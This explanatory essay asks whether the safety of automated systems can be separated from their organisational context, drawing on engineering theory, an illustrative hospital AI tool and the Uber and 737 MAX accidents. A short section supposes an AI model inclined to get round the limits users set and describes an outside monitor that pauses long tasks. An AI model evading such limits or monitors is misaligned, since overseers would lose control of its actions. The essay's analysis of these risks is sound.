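# Can the safety of automated systems be separated from the people and organisations around them?

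## What would it mean to separate a machine's safety from its surroundings?

An automated system is software or a machine that carries out part of a task without a person directing each step. Lifts, autopilots and programs that check X-rays for tumours are all examples, whether or not they use artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers can test such a system by itself before anyone depends on it. Once in use, it operates in a building, a cockpit or a hospital, among people who often have too little time to follow their procedures, and those conditions affect whether anyone gets hurt. The people who build, buy and regulate automated systems disagree about how much safety depends on the machine and how much on the people and organisations around it.

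If safety depends mostly on the machine, a laboratory can test the machine once and every buyer can rely on the certificate. If it depends mostly on the people and organisations around the machine, the certificate is less reliable than it appears. Each hospital or railway then has to do part of the safety work itself, and it becomes harder to decide who is responsible for an accident.

### Reliable is not the same as safe

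Safety engineers distinguish between several words that people often use interchangeably. A component is one part of a larger system, considered by itself, such as an AI model, a sensor or an alarm. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics who works on accident prevention, defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function. Both definitions depend on requirements that someone set or assumed beforehand. Leveson points out that when a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say that the brakes failed.

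The same book defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an event that involves an unplanned and unacceptable loss. In her slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson also counts property damage, pollution and even a delayed product launch as losses, though for most of the machines discussed here the loss that matters is harm to people. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, though no harm has yet occurred. For example, a fire door that somebody has propped open is a hazard even when there is no fire.

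An automated train door can be reliable without being safe. Leveson gives two rules for such doors that conflict: they must stay shut unless the train has stopped in line with a platform, and they must open anywhere if passengers have to get out in an emergency. Suppose a manufacturer builds a door controller to the first rule only, and it works without a fault for twenty years. Then a train fills with smoke in a tunnel. Nothing has failed, but the passengers cannot get out because the controller holds the doors shut, as its specification requires.

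Now suppose another manufacturer builds a controller that meets both rules but has a poor sensor. Once a week it wrongly registers an open door, and because the train cannot move off until every door registers as shut, it sits at the platform until a guard comes to look. This controller is unreliable and, in this respect at least, safe. Engineers call such a design fail-safe, meaning that it fails into a harmless state. (Harmless on most railways, anyway. At an overcrowded underground platform a stuck train may be a hazard of its own.)

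The guard who comes to look has a checklist for stuck doors. The checklist is a process, which is a written or settled sequence of steps for doing a piece of work. If the guard smells burning halfway through, the checklist may have no step for that, and the guard has to use judgement. Judgement means deciding what to do where no rule settles the case, including whether a rule applies at all. Processes are designed, just as machines are, so a line drawn around the machine leaves other designed things outside it. *Safety III* (2026) counts infection-control procedures and order sets (ready-made bundles of a doctor's orders) among the engineered artefacts of healthcare, along with pacemakers. A sociotechnical system consists of the machine, the people who use it, and the procedures, incentives and rules through which they use it.

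### A tool that flags bleeding on head scans

Bleeding inside the skull can kill within hours, and it shows up on a CT scan, a set of X-ray slices through the head. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a tool that looks for such bleeding to illustrate their framework for human oversight, the assigned work of monitoring an automated system and intervening to reduce risk. They list what can go wrong in the task: missed findings, delayed diagnosis and medical interventions that the patient did not need. Imagine a hospital that buys a tool of this kind. (All figures about this hospital are illustrative.)

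An elderly man arrives at night after a fall, and the emergency doctor orders a head scan. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's digital archive, which the IT department has set up to pass a copy to the AI model. The model returns a probability of bleeding and highlights suspicious regions. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the scan gets a flag and moves to the top of the reading list of the radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images. The radiologist reads the scan and writes a report. The emergency doctor then decides whether to call a neurosurgeon, keep the man under observation or send him home.

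The hospital protocol links these steps by requiring the radiologist to read a flagged scan within fifteen minutes and telephone the emergency doctor if there is bleeding. It may or may not cover what happens to scans without a flag. The vendor and the regulator are also involved, though neither meets the patient. The vendor trained the model, wrote the instructions for use and sends out updates. The regulator allowed the vendor to sell the tool for sorting the reading list, not for making a diagnosis.

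Of every 1,000 head scans at this hospital, 50 show bleeding. The model flags 45 of those and misses 5. It also flags 50 scans without bleeding, so the radiologist receives 95 flags, slightly more than half of them false. A missed scan at the bottom of a long reading list is a hazard, and it becomes an accident if the patient deteriorates before anyone looks at it.

The same hazard can arise while the model performs exactly as it did in testing. Suppose the IT department installs a second scanner and nobody adds it to the archive's forwarding rule. Its images never reach the model, so they get no flag, and on the reading list they look just like scans on which the model found nothing. The vendor could say that the hospital set the tool up wrongly, and the hospital could reply that a well-designed tool would show which scans hadn't been processed. Both have a point, and it isn't obvious how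 to say whether the machine was safe without first siding with one of them.

### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask whether a machine's safety can be separated from its surroundings may be asking about measurement, engineering or responsibility.

The measurement question is whether a machine's safety can be measured without specifying how the machine will be used. Using only old scans, a vendor can establish that its model finds 45 bleeds in 50 without involving a hospital. Two hospitals might then buy the model and use it differently. In one, a radiologist reads every scan within the hour, and the model's flags only change the order in which scans are read. In the other, no radiologist works at night, and the emergency doctor sends patients home when no flag appears, which goes beyond the purpose the regulator allowed. The model misses 5 bleeds in 50 at both hospitals. On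 one view, the vendor's test measured the model's safety, and the second hospital lost that safety through misuse. On another, the test measured only accuracy, and safety can't be assessed without knowing how a hospital is staffed and what its doctors do when no flag appears.

In engineering terms, separating a machine's safety from its surroundings would mean building safety into one part so that it holds whatever people do around it. Some devices come close. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper on competing schools of safety research, recommends replacing hazardous materials with harmless ones, and using plugs and sockets that make it harder to connect the wrong wires. A plug that does not fit prevents the mistake even if the technician is forgetful or careless. A label reading "not analysed" on the radiologist's list is weaker, since it helps only if somebody notices it and knows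 what to do. Much of what designers can add to the scan tool is similarly weak, though perhaps not all of it. For example, the software could prevent anyone from closing a case until the model or a radiologist has examined the scan.

The responsibility question is whether a law, a contract or a custom can make one party answer for safety. A contract could, for example, oblige the vendor to pay for every missed bleed. But that would help find more bleeds only if the prospect of paying led the vendor to build a better tool, and it might lead the hospital to take less care.

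These questions can have different answers without contradiction. A hospital manager could decide that an accuracy figure means little for safety until someone specifies what the model will be used for, that a software lock removes one particular hazard by itself, and that a single named person should still answer for the whole service. People make mistakes when they treat an answer to one question as an answer to another. They might conclude that the hospital is to blame for the next death because the vendor has shown that its model is accurate, or that a radiologist could have prevented the harm because a court held the radiologist liable.

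### Where the question came from

The word "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. After the Second World War the government had nationalised the mines and was mechanising them, but output did not rise in step with mechanisation, and about one shift in five was lost to absence. Mechanised "longwall" mining, in which a large workforce cuts coal along one long face, had divided the job into single tasks, with one man assigned to each and supervisors to coordinate them. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that in 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner training as a researcher at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, visited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported a different way of working in a new seam called the Haighmoor. Small groups there used the machines but swapped roles and shifts and managed themselves with little supervision,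 much as miners had done before mechanisation. Trist found few accidents there, little absence and high output.

Trist and Bamforth published their first study in 1951. They had seen that miners and managers at the Haighmoor could choose how to organise the work, which contradicted the common assumption that engineers choose the technology and the technology then determines the organisation.

A later Tavistock study, *Alternative Work Organizations* by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, measured the results of such a choice. It compared two longwall units in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of roles. The divided unit had 38 face workers in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay, while the shared unit had 41 who rotated through the tasks and split one pay packet equally. In the divided unit, the men who loaded the coal also set the roof supports, without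 much thought for the men who had to move the equipment forward on the next shift. In the shared unit, a man who left a mess might well have to deal with it himself later, and would lose money by it either way. The divided unit lost 6.8% of possible shifts to accidents, and the shared unit lost 3.2%. Absence for all reasons was 20.0% in the divided unit and 8.2% in the shared unit.

Those are large differences for two units with nearly the same equipment, but they come from a single pair, and the men were not randomly assigned. The shared unit also had thicker coal (26 inches against 21), fewer interruptions from haulage and a different pay system, so we cannot tell from the figures which of these factors, or the division of labour, caused the differences. The number of shifts lost to accidents also does not tell us how many accidents happened. Trist and colleagues explain the gap in absence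 partly by stress, since a man who could rotate away from a bad stretch of roof had less reason to stay at home. Safety was not their main subject, and Trist names economic performance and job satisfaction as the outcomes that depend on a good fit between people and equipment. He does mention hospitals, whose dilemmas he considers complicated because hospitals are sociotechnical and also exist to meet people's psychological and social needs.

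Aerospace engineers came to a similar idea in the 1950s. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, Leveson describes how they began to treat safety as a property of a whole system while working on intercontinental missiles. The idea reached a wider public after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Engineering a Safer World* notes that the operators had followed the instructions from their training, and that this contributed to the accident. Investigators could not blame it simply on a broken part or on disobedient staff. The sociologist Charles Perrow later argued that some technologies are so complex and so tightly linked that accidents in them are normal. Other researchers studied organisations that ran dangerous technology but seemed to have remarkably few accidents, such as air traffic control.

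The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen went through much of this history in his own career. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he describes how his group at Risø National Laboratory started out designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. When they compared their results with accident records, they found that they had to study the operators and their displays, then the people who planned the operators' work, then the managers, and finally the law. They also found that when they improved safety in one place, people often adapted in ways that cancelled the gain.

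Rasmussen drew the result as a ladder. The hazardous process is at the bottom, and above it are the staff, the management, the company, the regulators and industry associations, and the government. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass down the ladder, and people at each level have to interpret them and add local detail before the level below can use them. Logs, incident reports and accident analyses pass back up. In this picture, safety is a matter of control. People at each level try to keep the process within limits, and they can do so only if they get good information from below in time. He was especially worried that the levels change at different speeds, with technology changing faster than management, and management faster than legislation.

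The head-scan tool fits the ladder fairly well. The scan and the model are at the bottom, the radiologist and the emergency doctor are the staff, and the hospital's managers write the protocol under rules set further up. The vendor fits less neatly because it is a separate company with its own management and staff, and its software updates can affect patients without going through the hospital's management.

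Computer scientists have recently reopened the question for general-purpose AI models. Developers test these models before release, and other people then use them in ways that nobody listed beforehand. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the assumption that safety is a property of the model. A reply from the same year, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, defends safety work on the model itself for some risks.

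## Can one part be shown to be safe on its own?

Engineers certify parts separately every day, and modern industry depends on it. A carmaker buys microcontrollers and communication software from suppliers who have never seen the car. Such a product is called a "safety element out of context" in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, a handbook from the trade association of Germany's electrical industry, covers how to use one in software. The supplier guesses what safety requirements a future car will place on the part, builds the part to meet them and gathers evidence that it does. The supplier also writes a safety manual that lists the assumptions of use, which are conditions about surroundings, users or upkeep that must hold for the part's safety claim to be valid.

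The carmaker then has to check that the guessed requirements match the real ones and that the car meets every assumption. If either check fails, the carmaker must add safety measures or buy a different part. ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook the effort this takes. Its guideline also gives the example of software for a steering-column lock, which must never engage while the car is moving. The software gets the car's speed in messages from another control unit, and a message that wrongly gave the speed as zero could lock the steering on a motorway. So the engineers make the software accept a speed of zero only if the message arrived intact and in sequence. But an intact message can still contain a wrong measurement, so the engineers of the whole car have to supply a speed signal that meets the standard's strictest level.

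Railways have relied on safeguards of this kind since the nineteenth century. An interlocking, once a frame of levers and now often a computer, stops a signaller from clearing a signal until the points are locked in position and no other train has permission to cross the route. It works however tired the signaller is, but it depends on equipment that detects every train and on drivers who stop at red. Passive safeguards, which work without sensing or doing anything, depend on even less. The shielding in the walls of a CT room protects people in the corridor even on a night shift or under a bad manager, unless someone drills through it or installs a more powerful scanner.

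Computer scientists call the logic behind these cases a contract. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) defines a contract as a set of assumptions A and a guarantee G. If the surroundings meet A, the part delivers G. A supplier who knows A and G can develop and test the part without knowing anything else about the system. To join two parts, an engineer shows that one part's guarantee satisfies the other's assumptions. If a supplier later changes a part, the engineer may only need to redo the argument for that connection, and the evidence for the other parts still holds.

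For the head-scan tool, the vendor's contract might be that if every head scan reaches the model in the right format (A), the model flags at least 45 of every 50 bleeds (G). The IT department has to make the archive satisfy A, and when it installs a second scanner, somebody has to check the connection between the archive and the model again. The method suits this part of the system well, but a contract for the whole service would need an assumption such as "a radiologist reads every flagged scan within fifteen minutes". No component guarantees that, and the hospital relies instead on a rota and a protocol that staff mostly follow.

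### What the contract leaves open

The contract offers no guarantee for the times when A is false. By the ordinary rules of probability, the total risk is

P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a supplier sells a million copies of some part (all figures here are illustrative). For 99% of them the assumptions hold, and the chance of harm over a year is 0.0001. For the other 1% the assumptions fail, and the chance is 0.05. The 990,000 copies in good surroundings cause 99 harms, and the 10,000 in bad surroundings cause 500. The total risk is about 0.0006, six times what the supplier's evidence would suggest, and about 83% of it comes from failed assumptions. The supplier, the buyer and the designer could each try to reduce it:

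| Change (illustrative) | Harms per million copies | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 599 | – |
| Part is ten times safer when A holds | 510 | 15% |
| A fails a tenth as often | 150 | 75% |
| Harm is a tenth as likely when A fails | 149 | 75% |

The supplier can influence more than the 15%. Suppliers usually can't control whether A holds, but they can often change what the part does when it doesn't. The check on the speed message in the steering lock and the "not analysed" label on the radiologist's list are both improvements of this kind. The second term therefore depends partly on how the supplier designs the part.

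The first term also depends partly on the surroundings. ZVEI points out that software doesn't wear out and fail at random as hardware does. A software fault either violates a safety requirement or it doesn't. For a program, P(harm given A) therefore depends mostly on how often people use it in situations where a fault matters, and this can differ between two buyers who both follow the manual. A P(A) of 99% is also harder to maintain than it looks. If a manual lists twenty assumptions, and each holds independently in 99.95% of installations, all twenty hold in only about 99%.

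Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the same formula with A standing for "the argument is sound". They argue that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is conditional on the report containing no serious mistake. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of such a mistake, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if the report contains one. The probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A safety certificate could be wrong because the surroundings break an assumption or because the engineers reasoned badly from it. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps, because both arguments would have to be wrong for the conclusion to lose its support.

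Ord and colleagues add that the correction matters mainly when the reported risk is very low. The same holds for parts. With the head-scan tool, the model itself is the larger problem. This example treats an unflagged bleed as the bad outcome, though strictly it is only a hazard. Unflagged bleeds make up 5 of every 1,000 scans that reach the model and 50 of every 1,000 that bypass it. If 1% of scans bypass the model, 100,000 scans will include 495 unflagged bleeds that the model missed and 50 that bypassed it. A model that missed a tenth as many would cut the total by 82%.

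Failed assumptions account for most of the risk when the odds that they fail exceed the ratio between the two risks. For the head-scan tool the ratio is one to ten, so the two terms are equal when one scan in eleven bypasses the model. If the forgotten second scanner takes 30% of the hospital's head scans, the bypass accounts for about four unflagged bleeds in five. For the supplier's part above, the ratio was one to five hundred, so a failure rate of one in a hundred was far above the threshold. As engineers improve a part, further work on it therefore eventually gains little, and this happens sooner if buyers are careless about the assumptions.

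### Accidents without a broken part

The arithmetic treats A as something one can write down and check. Nancy Leveson's more basic objection is that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interactions between parts, and that accidents can happen while every part works to its specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) builds on her work. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells cases apart. The paper gives a practical definition of emergence, in which a property is emergent if one can describe it simply for the whole system but only in a needlessly complicated way for the parts.

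At the hospital, for example, moving a flagged scan up the reading list pushes others down. Suppose the vendor lowers the model's threshold, so that it flags 47 bleeds in 50 instead of 45, but false flags rise from 50 to 150 per 1,000 scans (these figures are again illustrative). The model now misses fewer bleeds, but about twice as many flagged scans go ahead of the three it still misses. On a busy night, the extra delay could do more harm than the two additional finds prevent. Whether it does depends on how many radiologists are on duty, so testing the model alone would not settle the question.

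A defender of contracts can answer that this is an assumption like any other, and that the vendor should write "at least two radiologists on duty" into the manual. That works once somebody has noticed the interaction. Under the definition of emergence used by Kroll and colleagues, a complete list of such assumptions would be long and hard to write but not impossible, so much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can finish it. They mention a fault on a Space Shuttle mission in which a crack in a sensor circuit turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules then interpreted the sensors differently. It is hard to imagine an engineer writing down the assumption that this would not happen.

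A safety standard can also exclude some of these hazards by definition. ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, not how well a system performs when nothing is wrong, according to the scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) objected that machine learning can create new hazards without any component malfunctioning, and recommended a wider definition of hazard. A driver who trusts a lane-keeping system too much is in danger even if the system works as intended. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind, but engineers still have to identify them.

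Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) uses two properties to explain where the list is hardest to finish. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see, for example because two unrelated machines share a pipe or a power supply. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly and with little slack, so nobody has time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a timetabling mistake can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear power stations have both properties, and Perrow argued that small failures in them will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them.

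Extra safety devices can therefore backfire, since each is one more part that can interact with the rest. Perrow thought society should consider radically redesigning or giving up complex, tightly coupled technologies that could cause a catastrophe. A well-known weakness of his theory is that he offers no scale for complexity or coupling, so two analysts can classify the same plant differently. He also calls accidents "normal" because they are bound to happen eventually, not because they are frequent. Such an accident could happen once in ten years or once in ten thousand, and a government choosing between power stations would want to know how often to expect one.

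By Perrow's criteria, the head-scan tool is a fairly mild case, because the radiologist can reorder the list and a worried emergency doctor can pick up the phone. But a patient whose bleed is growing has much less time to spare.

### When parts can be treated separately

Before Perrow described the difficult cases, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, had described the easy ones. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) he observed that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. He imagined a building with good insulation between its rooms and only thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out quickly, while the rooms take far longer to affect each other. Over a few minutes, one can predict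 a cubicle's temperature from its own room alone. Over a day the other rooms matter too, but only through each room's average temperature.

As a rough test, Simon's account allows an engineer to study a part by itself if the influences across its boundary are weak and the period is too short for them to add up. A vendor can measure misses on stored scans because nothing in the hospital alters the model's calculations overnight. But over a year of mostly correct flags, a radiologist may start to read unflagged scans less carefully, and a two-week trial in a new hospital would probably miss the change.

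This test has a gap, because Simon was describing how systems ordinarily behave, and safety engineers also have to consider what happens when parts fail. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) illustrates this with the tyres of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In normal operation, a tyre affects the rest of the aircraft through its contact with the runway and the heat it gives off after take-off, and an engineer could write a contract covering both. But when a tyre disintegrates, pieces of it can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. Descriptions of how tyres and aircraft normally interact don't include this effect, and it might not exist on another aircraft, so somebody has to study the tyre on the particular aircraft. Rushby concludes that separate certification in its most general form isn't feasible.

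Rushby did think it feasible to show that some aircraft software is safe on its own, under conditions that engineers have to create. Traditionally each function, such as the autopilot, had its own computer, so a crash in one could hardly damage another. This made the functions nearly decomposable by design, but it is expensive, and manufacturers were moving several functions onto shared computers. Rushby's first condition is partitioning, which means that the shared platform must prevent a failed program from corrupting another program's memory or blocking its communications. The platform has to do this from outside the program, because nobody can rely on a failed program to behave well.

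Besides its normal contract, each program needs others that state what it guarantees when its neighbours have failed. The software for the thrust reverser, which helps slow the aircraft after landing, may use data from the engine controller, but it must do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt. In the extreme case, a program behaves safely whatever its neighbours do, so its set of assumptions, A, is empty. Rushby also requires that failures stay contained. If one program falls back to a weaker guarantee, this must not make the next program fall back even further and so weaken the first program's guarantee again.

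These conditions lead to some designs that look wrong at first, such as programs that send messages without waiting for confirmation that they were received. A program that waits for confirmation will wait for ever if the recipient has crashed, so the failure spreads. The head-scan tool could cause the same problem in the hospital. If the archive held back every scan until the model responded, a crashed model would leave the radiologist with nothing to read. The archive can avoid this by sending the images to the radiologist without waiting for the model, then adding the flag when it arrives.

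On Rushby's account, engineers who want to treat parts separately have to do the work of building that separation. His programs exchange a limited set of numbers over a channel designed for the purpose. People are harder to partition, because nobody can stop a tired radiologist from drawing conclusions from a missing flag the way a computer can stop one program from writing to another's memory.

### Is safety a property of an AI model?

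The problem of assumptions is extreme for the developer of a general-purpose AI model, because millions of people use the same model. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of AI safety work. Downstream work is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. Upstream work examines the model before anyone has decided what to use it for, for example to see whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

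According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, those who want to regulate models directly argue that developers can reduce the risk from many later uses at once by acting when they train or release a model. They also argue that some outputs are so harmful in themselves that it is most efficient to stop them at that stage. In its own essay, the institute is more sympathetic to critics of this approach. It warns that companies may not reduce overall harm by each making their own component less hazardous, because nobody is examining how the components interact.

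Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) is the best-known statement of the critics' case. It deals mostly with misuse and argues that the model lacks the information to recognise it. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may be word for word an ordinary email with a deadline and a link. The harmful part is the linked page, which the attacker never shows the model. To refuse all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Likewise, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

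Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them. The first version of their essay also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They accepted the correction and added that many developers have their models refuse all nudes, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff. A model can't reliably separate good requests from bad ones for either nudes or emails, but refusing all nudes affects most users little, while refusing all emails would make the product useless. Whether a developer can deal with a misuse inside the model therefore depends partly on how much legitimate use would be lost.

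Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied about two months later in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He accepts a number of Narayanan and Kapoor's points, but argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This contradicts the original essay less than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say outright that aligning and testing models is not useless. Their main thesis is about measurement, that most safety questions can't be posed without specifying a context, while O'Keefe is making an engineering claim, that changing the model is sometimes the best remedy. A developer could accept both and decide, knowing the likely contexts, to change the model.

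Kroll and colleagues take a harder line than either, arguing that AI safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations, incentives and surroundings in which companies develop and use AI. They argue that the field is repeating mistakes from earlier disasters: underestimating risk, rewarding the wrong things, working in a permanent rush, suppressing bad news, inferring that a system is safe because its components are, and pushing responsibility onto operators. They favour mostly organisational remedies, such as giving critics real influence over decisions and keeping records that let investigators trace a failure back to a choice. They consider good test scores for a model necessary but not enough to establish safety.

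One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used patients' past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because Black patients spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Testing how well the model predicted costs would not have exposed the flaw, because finding it requires knowing what the prediction is for and how American healthcare works. The example supports what Kroll and colleagues say about measurement. It supports what they say about remedies less clearly, because a developer who understood the problem could have trained the model on a better measure of illness.

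Kroll and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from disasters, which support one half of their argument better than the other. These cases refute the idea that good components are always enough, but they can't show how often good components were enough, because investigators rarely report on systems that run without accidents. Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, because they think risk comes from interactions within real systems. But a model might have a dangerous tendency that shows up in nearly every system it becomes part of, and we can't learn whether one does from past accidents in reactors and aircraft.

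### Properties that travel with the model

Some properties of a model stay the same wherever it is used. A copy of a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, has the same knowledge and tendencies in a hospital as in a terrorist's flat. If safety work on the model alone makes sense for anything, it should make sense for these properties.

A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is hazardous, but whether it leads to harm also depends on laboratories, raw materials and practical skill outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this hazard was small because the information was already on the internet and the practical steps were the hard part. They were judging the models of early 2024, and their premise weakens with each practical step that a newer model can coach someone through. They might still be right that most of the defences should be outside the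 model.

The contract arithmetic gives some support to O'Keefe here. Let A be the assumption that no user wants to make a weapon. Across millions of users, A is certainly false, and the developer can't make it true. The developer can still make harm less likely when A is false, and a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, or reliably withholds it, does this for every user at once. Controls on who can buy dangerous biological materials reduce the same probability and also cover people who never use AI. Each measure is still useful when the other is in place. How much the model can contribute depends on whether developers can remove the dangerous knowledge without also removing most of ordinary biology, which is Simon's question about parts applied to a model's knowledge.

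Tests of this kind can also show danger more easily than safety, because a tester needs only one realistic setting in which a model helps someone do serious harm to show that it is dangerous, but would have to cover every setting to show that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, since any model can be misused, testers who deliberately attack models should focus on finding out what attackers have newly become able to do, early enough for others to prepare defences. This conclusion doesn't depend on the rest of their argument.

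Trained dispositions also carry over from one system to another, though less reliably. A disposition is a tendency that a model has acquired in training, such as refusing certain requests or keeping to limits that the user has set. A model inclined to get round its limits would be a hazard in any system that gave it the means, even if no user intended harm. The phishing argument doesn't apply here, because the model's tendency doesn't depend on what the user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to risks other than misuse.

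OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as long tasks went on. It reports that after it trained them to remember better, they stayed within bounds for longer. The training changed the model itself, so every user would benefit. OpenAI also built a monitor outside the model that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it and alert the user. By its own account, then, the company treated the problem as partly a property of the model and didn't rely on the training alone.

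In this example, testers also assume that people will use the model for tasks about as long as those in the test, and they can easily forget to write that down. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes the same problem with chatbots, whose safety training can become less effective in long conversations. It adds that car manufacturers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even abuse that the law or the sales contract forbids. By that standard, a developer could not defend a chatbot by stating in the terms of service that conversations should be short.

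A tester also assumes that the model will stay the same after the test. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that developers usually collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and only then release it, so a conversation with a user doesn't change the model's weights. If a model instead kept learning from its users, a hospital could within months be using a model that no one had tested, even though the original certificate was still on file.

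## What do investigated accidents show?

After a serious accident, investigators can often reconstruct what a machine did second by second, and what its owners had decided months earlier. Readers can therefore use their reports to partly test the arguments about components, by asking whether improving only the machine or only the organisation would have prevented the accident.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

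On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

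The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them, it could not detect that she was crossing the road, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

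The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber's engineers were worried about hard braking on false alarms, so they had programmed the software to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. By the time it ended, the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent the crash. In such cases, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gently.

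Volvo had fitted the car with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which to follow when commands conflicted. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its braking slowed the car enough for her to get clear in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber also ran a simulation, using software from six months after the crash that kept a record of an object's earlier positions and allowed for jaywalkers. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

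Both companies were testing their own products. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and Uber had revised its software knowing which case the earlier version had failed. But Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, also recreated the scene on a closed course, where a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it. A better machine would very probably have saved the woman's life even with the same inattentive driver, and the standard Volvo may have been good enough to do so.

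The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked up about a second before impact. NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The few checks they made, usually after someone reported a problem, had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule on phone use in less than a year.

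The self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its trainers prepared drivers for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators they met them routinely. The software, however, had no provision for jaywalkers.

A better organisation would probably also have prevented the crash, even with the same software. A second employee or regular checks of the recordings would have made it much more likely that somebody was watching the road. This is less certain than the answer about the machine, because it depends on people staying alert while they watch a system that rarely fails, which the NTSB considers people very poor at. A better organisation could also have found a way to keep Volvo's braking switched on. Uber's engineers did so within nine months of the crash, by changing their radar frequency and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. It is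 hard to say whether that counts as a better organisation or a better machine.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and its single sensor

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, and killed all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, which had a new automated subsystem called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to stalling. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle.

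MCAS took the angle of attack from one sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft that sensor was misaligned, according to the Indonesian investigation (Bellamy, 2019), so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The software responded to the faulty reading as Boeing had designed it to.

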